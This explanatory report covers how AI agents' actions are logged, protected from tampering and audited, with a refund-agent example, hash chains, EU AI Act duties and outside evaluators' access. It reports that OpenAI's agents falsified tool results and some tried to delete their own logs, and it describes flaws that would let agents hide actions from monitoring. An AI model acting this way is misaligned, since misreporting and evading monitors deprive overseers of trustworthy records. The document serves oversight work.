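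If the agent shares a login with staff, the shop's database can't show whether the agent or an employee made a change. Ezell and colleagues want a record of how the agent got access to each tool, for example with the user's credentials or through an account it created. Timestamps should come from the recorder's own clock, since METR had to estimate the times of most actions in the Hugging Face attack.

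Even a complete activity log can omit relevant facts about a tool. For example, a browser agent's log may consist of page snapshots, which don't show whether the user or the agent accepted a data collection policy in an earlier session, so someone has to save the browser's settings separately.

Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep an agent's written reasoning, but Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because it varies between models, it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and a provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. Without it, however, METR would have had little evidence of why OpenAI's agents falsified tool results. A developer could keep the reasoning in a separate encrypted store and let fewer people read it.

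### Storing activations or recomputing them

Activations take up far more space than text. The figures below assume a run of 20,000 tokens on a model with 60 layers, 8,000 numbers per activation and two bytes per number. Each token of text takes about four bytes.

| What the shop keeps | One run | 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| The text | 80 KB | 800 MB |
| One layer at one token | 16 KB | 160 MB |
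| One layer at every token | 320 MB | 3.2 TB |
| Every layer at every token | 19.2 GB | 192 TB |

The full activations take 240,000 times as much space as the text. A team that already knows which layer its probe reads could save only that layer's activations, but a later investigator might want those from a different layer.

The alternative to storing activations is to keep the exact tokens and the model's weights. Running the same tokens through the same weights reproduces the activations, apart from small rounding differences. The saved text has to include every prompt as the model received it, because an activation depends on all the text before it.

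Recomputing activations is easier than repeating the run, because an agent that starts the refund again may choose different steps and the shop's software may return different results. Ezell and colleagues recommend saving the random seed (the number used to generate the model's random choices) and settings such as temperature, which controls how random those choices are. The investigator would also need a copy of the starting state.

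Both approaches require access to the model itself. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, so METR could read its transcripts but not query it.

### Keeping the recorder out of the agent's reach

An agent with write access to its own log can remove the evidence of what it did. Some of OpenAI's agents tried this, and METR's transcripts survived only because a different system had written them. In October 2026, METR argued that developers should treat the tools that record and monitor agents as security-critical infrastructure.

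For the refund agent, this would mean running the recorder on a separate machine, under a login that the agent doesn't have. The recorder would accept new entries but no changes to old ones. It should also copy each request on its way to the payment service rather than rely on the harness to report calls afterwards, because an agent that takes control of the harness can also control its reports.

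Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that agents could have used one exploit to hide hundreds of their recent actions from monitoring, and that two settings could switch off monitoring for new agents. The researchers also estimated that only about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring. These findings aren't evidence that any agent exploited the weaknesses. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers hadn't verified the fixes.

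A separate recorder protects the log from the agent, but not from the company that runs both the agent and the recorder. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that outsiders still have to trust the company if it controls the log.

### A log that reveals later edits

A hash chain lets an outsider detect changes without storing the whole log. A hash function $H$ turns any input into a short fingerprint of fixed length. The fingerprint of each entry also depends on the fingerprint before it:

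$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the $i$th entry and $h_i$ is the hash of the log up to that entry. Readers can check a toy version by hand. In it, "looked up order 1042" is written as 12, a refund as its amount in pounds, and "resolved the ticket" as 7. The starting hash is $h_0 = 0$, and $H(h, e)$ is the remainder after dividing $10h + e$ by 97.

Suppose the agent refunded £400 instead of £40, and someone at the shop later edits the log to hide this.

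| Entry | Original value | Original hash | Edited value | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Looked up the order | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2. Issued a refund | 400 | 35 | 40 | 63 |
| 3. Resolved the ticket | 7 | 66 | 7 | 55 |

If the editor changes only the amount, the stored hash of 35 no longer matches the entry. A careful editor would recompute that hash and the later ones, making the log consistent again, with 55 as its last hash. An auditor who saw only the edited log would find nothing wrong, but one who had received 66 on the day of the refund would know that someone had changed the log, though not which entry.

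The toy function is easy to defeat because a refund of £497 has the same hash as one of £400. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

Bindschaedler and colleagues combine the hashes of many log entries into one hash and publish it on a public blockchain, where the operator can't change it. In tests on artificial workloads, their system detected every edit, deletion and reordering, and every attempt to show different histories to different people, with no false alarms. It added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per action, and publishing the hashes for 100,000 actions cost $2.30. The blockchain is useful when the parties haven't agreed on a neutral outside auditor or timestamping service to hold the hashes instead. With either method, an attacker who takes over the recording computer can write false new entries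 and rewrite any entry whose hash hasn't yet left the machine.

### Events missing from the log

A hash chain protects only the entries that reach the recorder. If the agent issues a second refund by a route the recorder doesn't cover, the log above still ends in 66 and passes every check. The checks also miss an entry that was false when it was recorded. If the payment service pays £400 but the recorder receives an entry for £40, the chain ends in 55 from the start, the auditor receives 55, and the hashes match.

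Zhao and colleagues prove in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) that, under stated assumptions, an auditor can't confirm a claim such as "every external action is logged" without an independent record that no such action can bypass. In their invented example, a firm says a person approves every external email its agent sends. An auditor can compare the agent's log, the approval server's log, and the mail gateway's delivery log.

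For one email, the agent's log, the gateway's log and the approval server's log all show the same recipient and attachment. For another, the agent's log shows that a user clicked a confirmation in the chat window and the gateway's log shows a delivery, but the approval server's log has no matching approval. That email contradicts the firm's claim, provided the approval server's log is complete. A third email can't be verified either way because the firm lost the approval server's log for that hour while moving its storage.

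The shop could use its payment provider's ledger in the same way, matching every payment to a log entry and every log entry to a payment. A payment without an entry would reveal the unrecorded refund, and a difference in amounts would reveal the false entry. The ledger wouldn't show that the agent had read stored card numbers, so the shop would need another independent record for that.

### Gaps in products and standards

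In August 2025, the security researcher Zack Korman reported a fault in the audit log of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's documents and email. If a user asked Copilot to summarise a file and not link to it, the log might not record that Copilot had read the file. Microsoft fixed the fault that month. A hash chain over the log wouldn't have helped, because it only detects tampering with entries that were recorded.

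A log entry can also omit details needed to check the agent's work. Zhao and colleagues note that a draft internet standard for authorising agents requires logs to include the action requested but does not require its arguments, such as the recipient of an email. A refund log that met only this minimum would show that the agent had issued a refund, but not the amount or the recipient.

Other records are kept only temporarily. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements to store nothing by default. A customer who noticed a missing refund after six weeks might find that the provider had already deleted its copy of the run. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default storage period that developers can extend for an investigation,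 and longer storage for agents that make purchases or help with financial decisions.

### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems. These include AI for the uses listed in its Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in certain products covered by its Annex I, such as medical devices. The shop's refund agent is probably in neither group, but a bank's agent that assesses people's creditworthiness would be in the first.

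| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, which develops the system or markets it under its own name | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer, which uses the system in its work | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

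Changes made in 2026 postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems with an Annex III use, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for those in Annex I products.

Zhao and colleagues point out that Article 12 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. A bank could therefore have the required logs and still be unable to show that a person had approved every decision. The Act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

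### Who may inspect the records

A company's own staff can usually read its logs, but outsiders need permission. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, METR asked AI companies to let independent researchers lead investigations of the most serious incidents, or at least review them in depth. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to read complete transcripts, interview staff, and run the models in similar situations to see whether they misbehave again. Investigators would also search the training data for similar incidents, since a transcript can't show whether training rewarded the behaviour. For the most thorough investigations, developers would remove parts of the training data and measure how the model's behaviour changed. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take months.

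Later agreements give outsiders part of this access. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access to its systems, as NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* report. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with its four outside assessors, including Apollo Research, which will have six people inside the company for four months. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the terms, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* gives more detail.

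| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Systems and data | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Code, data, training results and saved copies of models, for agreed claims, models and periods |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages them to share information as they would with a colleague | Only employees OpenAI has approved, though Apollo can suggest others |
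| Redactions | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| What the evaluator can say about redactions | It can object to them publicly without revealing the content | It can explain how they affect its conclusions |

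METR's terms are the most generous of three levels that Anthropic is developing. At the lowest level, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This makes good logs more valuable, because Apollo doesn't need OpenAI to confirm what it can establish from them. OpenAI could still ask to redact the evidence.

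In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Such messages could matter in an incident like the Hugging Face attack, where responders knew about the agents' message board in June and let the run continue. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI later fired, says the company is quietly retreating from that promise. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

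ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's work on model internals is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

### Reasons for restricting access

Privacy is a reason to limit access to almost any agent's records. The refund agent's transcripts, for example, contain customers' names, addresses and complaints. Ezell and colleagues suggest publishing redacted logs and giving fuller ones to investigators. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each action with its own key, so an auditor investigating three actions out of a thousand can receive only the keys for those three. This scheme depends on the operator's cooperation, and anyone who obtains the key for a whole batch can read everything in it.

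AI companies also worry that information about their models could help attackers. One solution is to let outsiders view that information without taking any of it with them. During the July and August review at OpenAI, the researchers worked under escort and used OpenAI devices that never left the building.

Trade secrets are harder to deal with because investigators may need them to judge a risk. Details of training could help explain why a model cheats, but could also help a competitor build a better one. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that AI companies fear evaluators will take such information to rivals. Measures under discussion include having employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. An observer might protect secrets but could also make other employees less willing to speak openly.

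Redacting evaluators' published reports protects secrets, but it can prevent readers from checking the conclusions. After the summer review, OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public received a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. The newer agreements at least let METR and Apollo say when redactions matter.

Critics also object that the companies choose their own evaluators and can decide whether to invite them back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, says evaluators know that they give something up for their access. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. METR and Redwood stand by their report on the Hugging Face attack and praise the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But they acknowledge that when drafting, editing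 and redacting the report, they took into account the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents.
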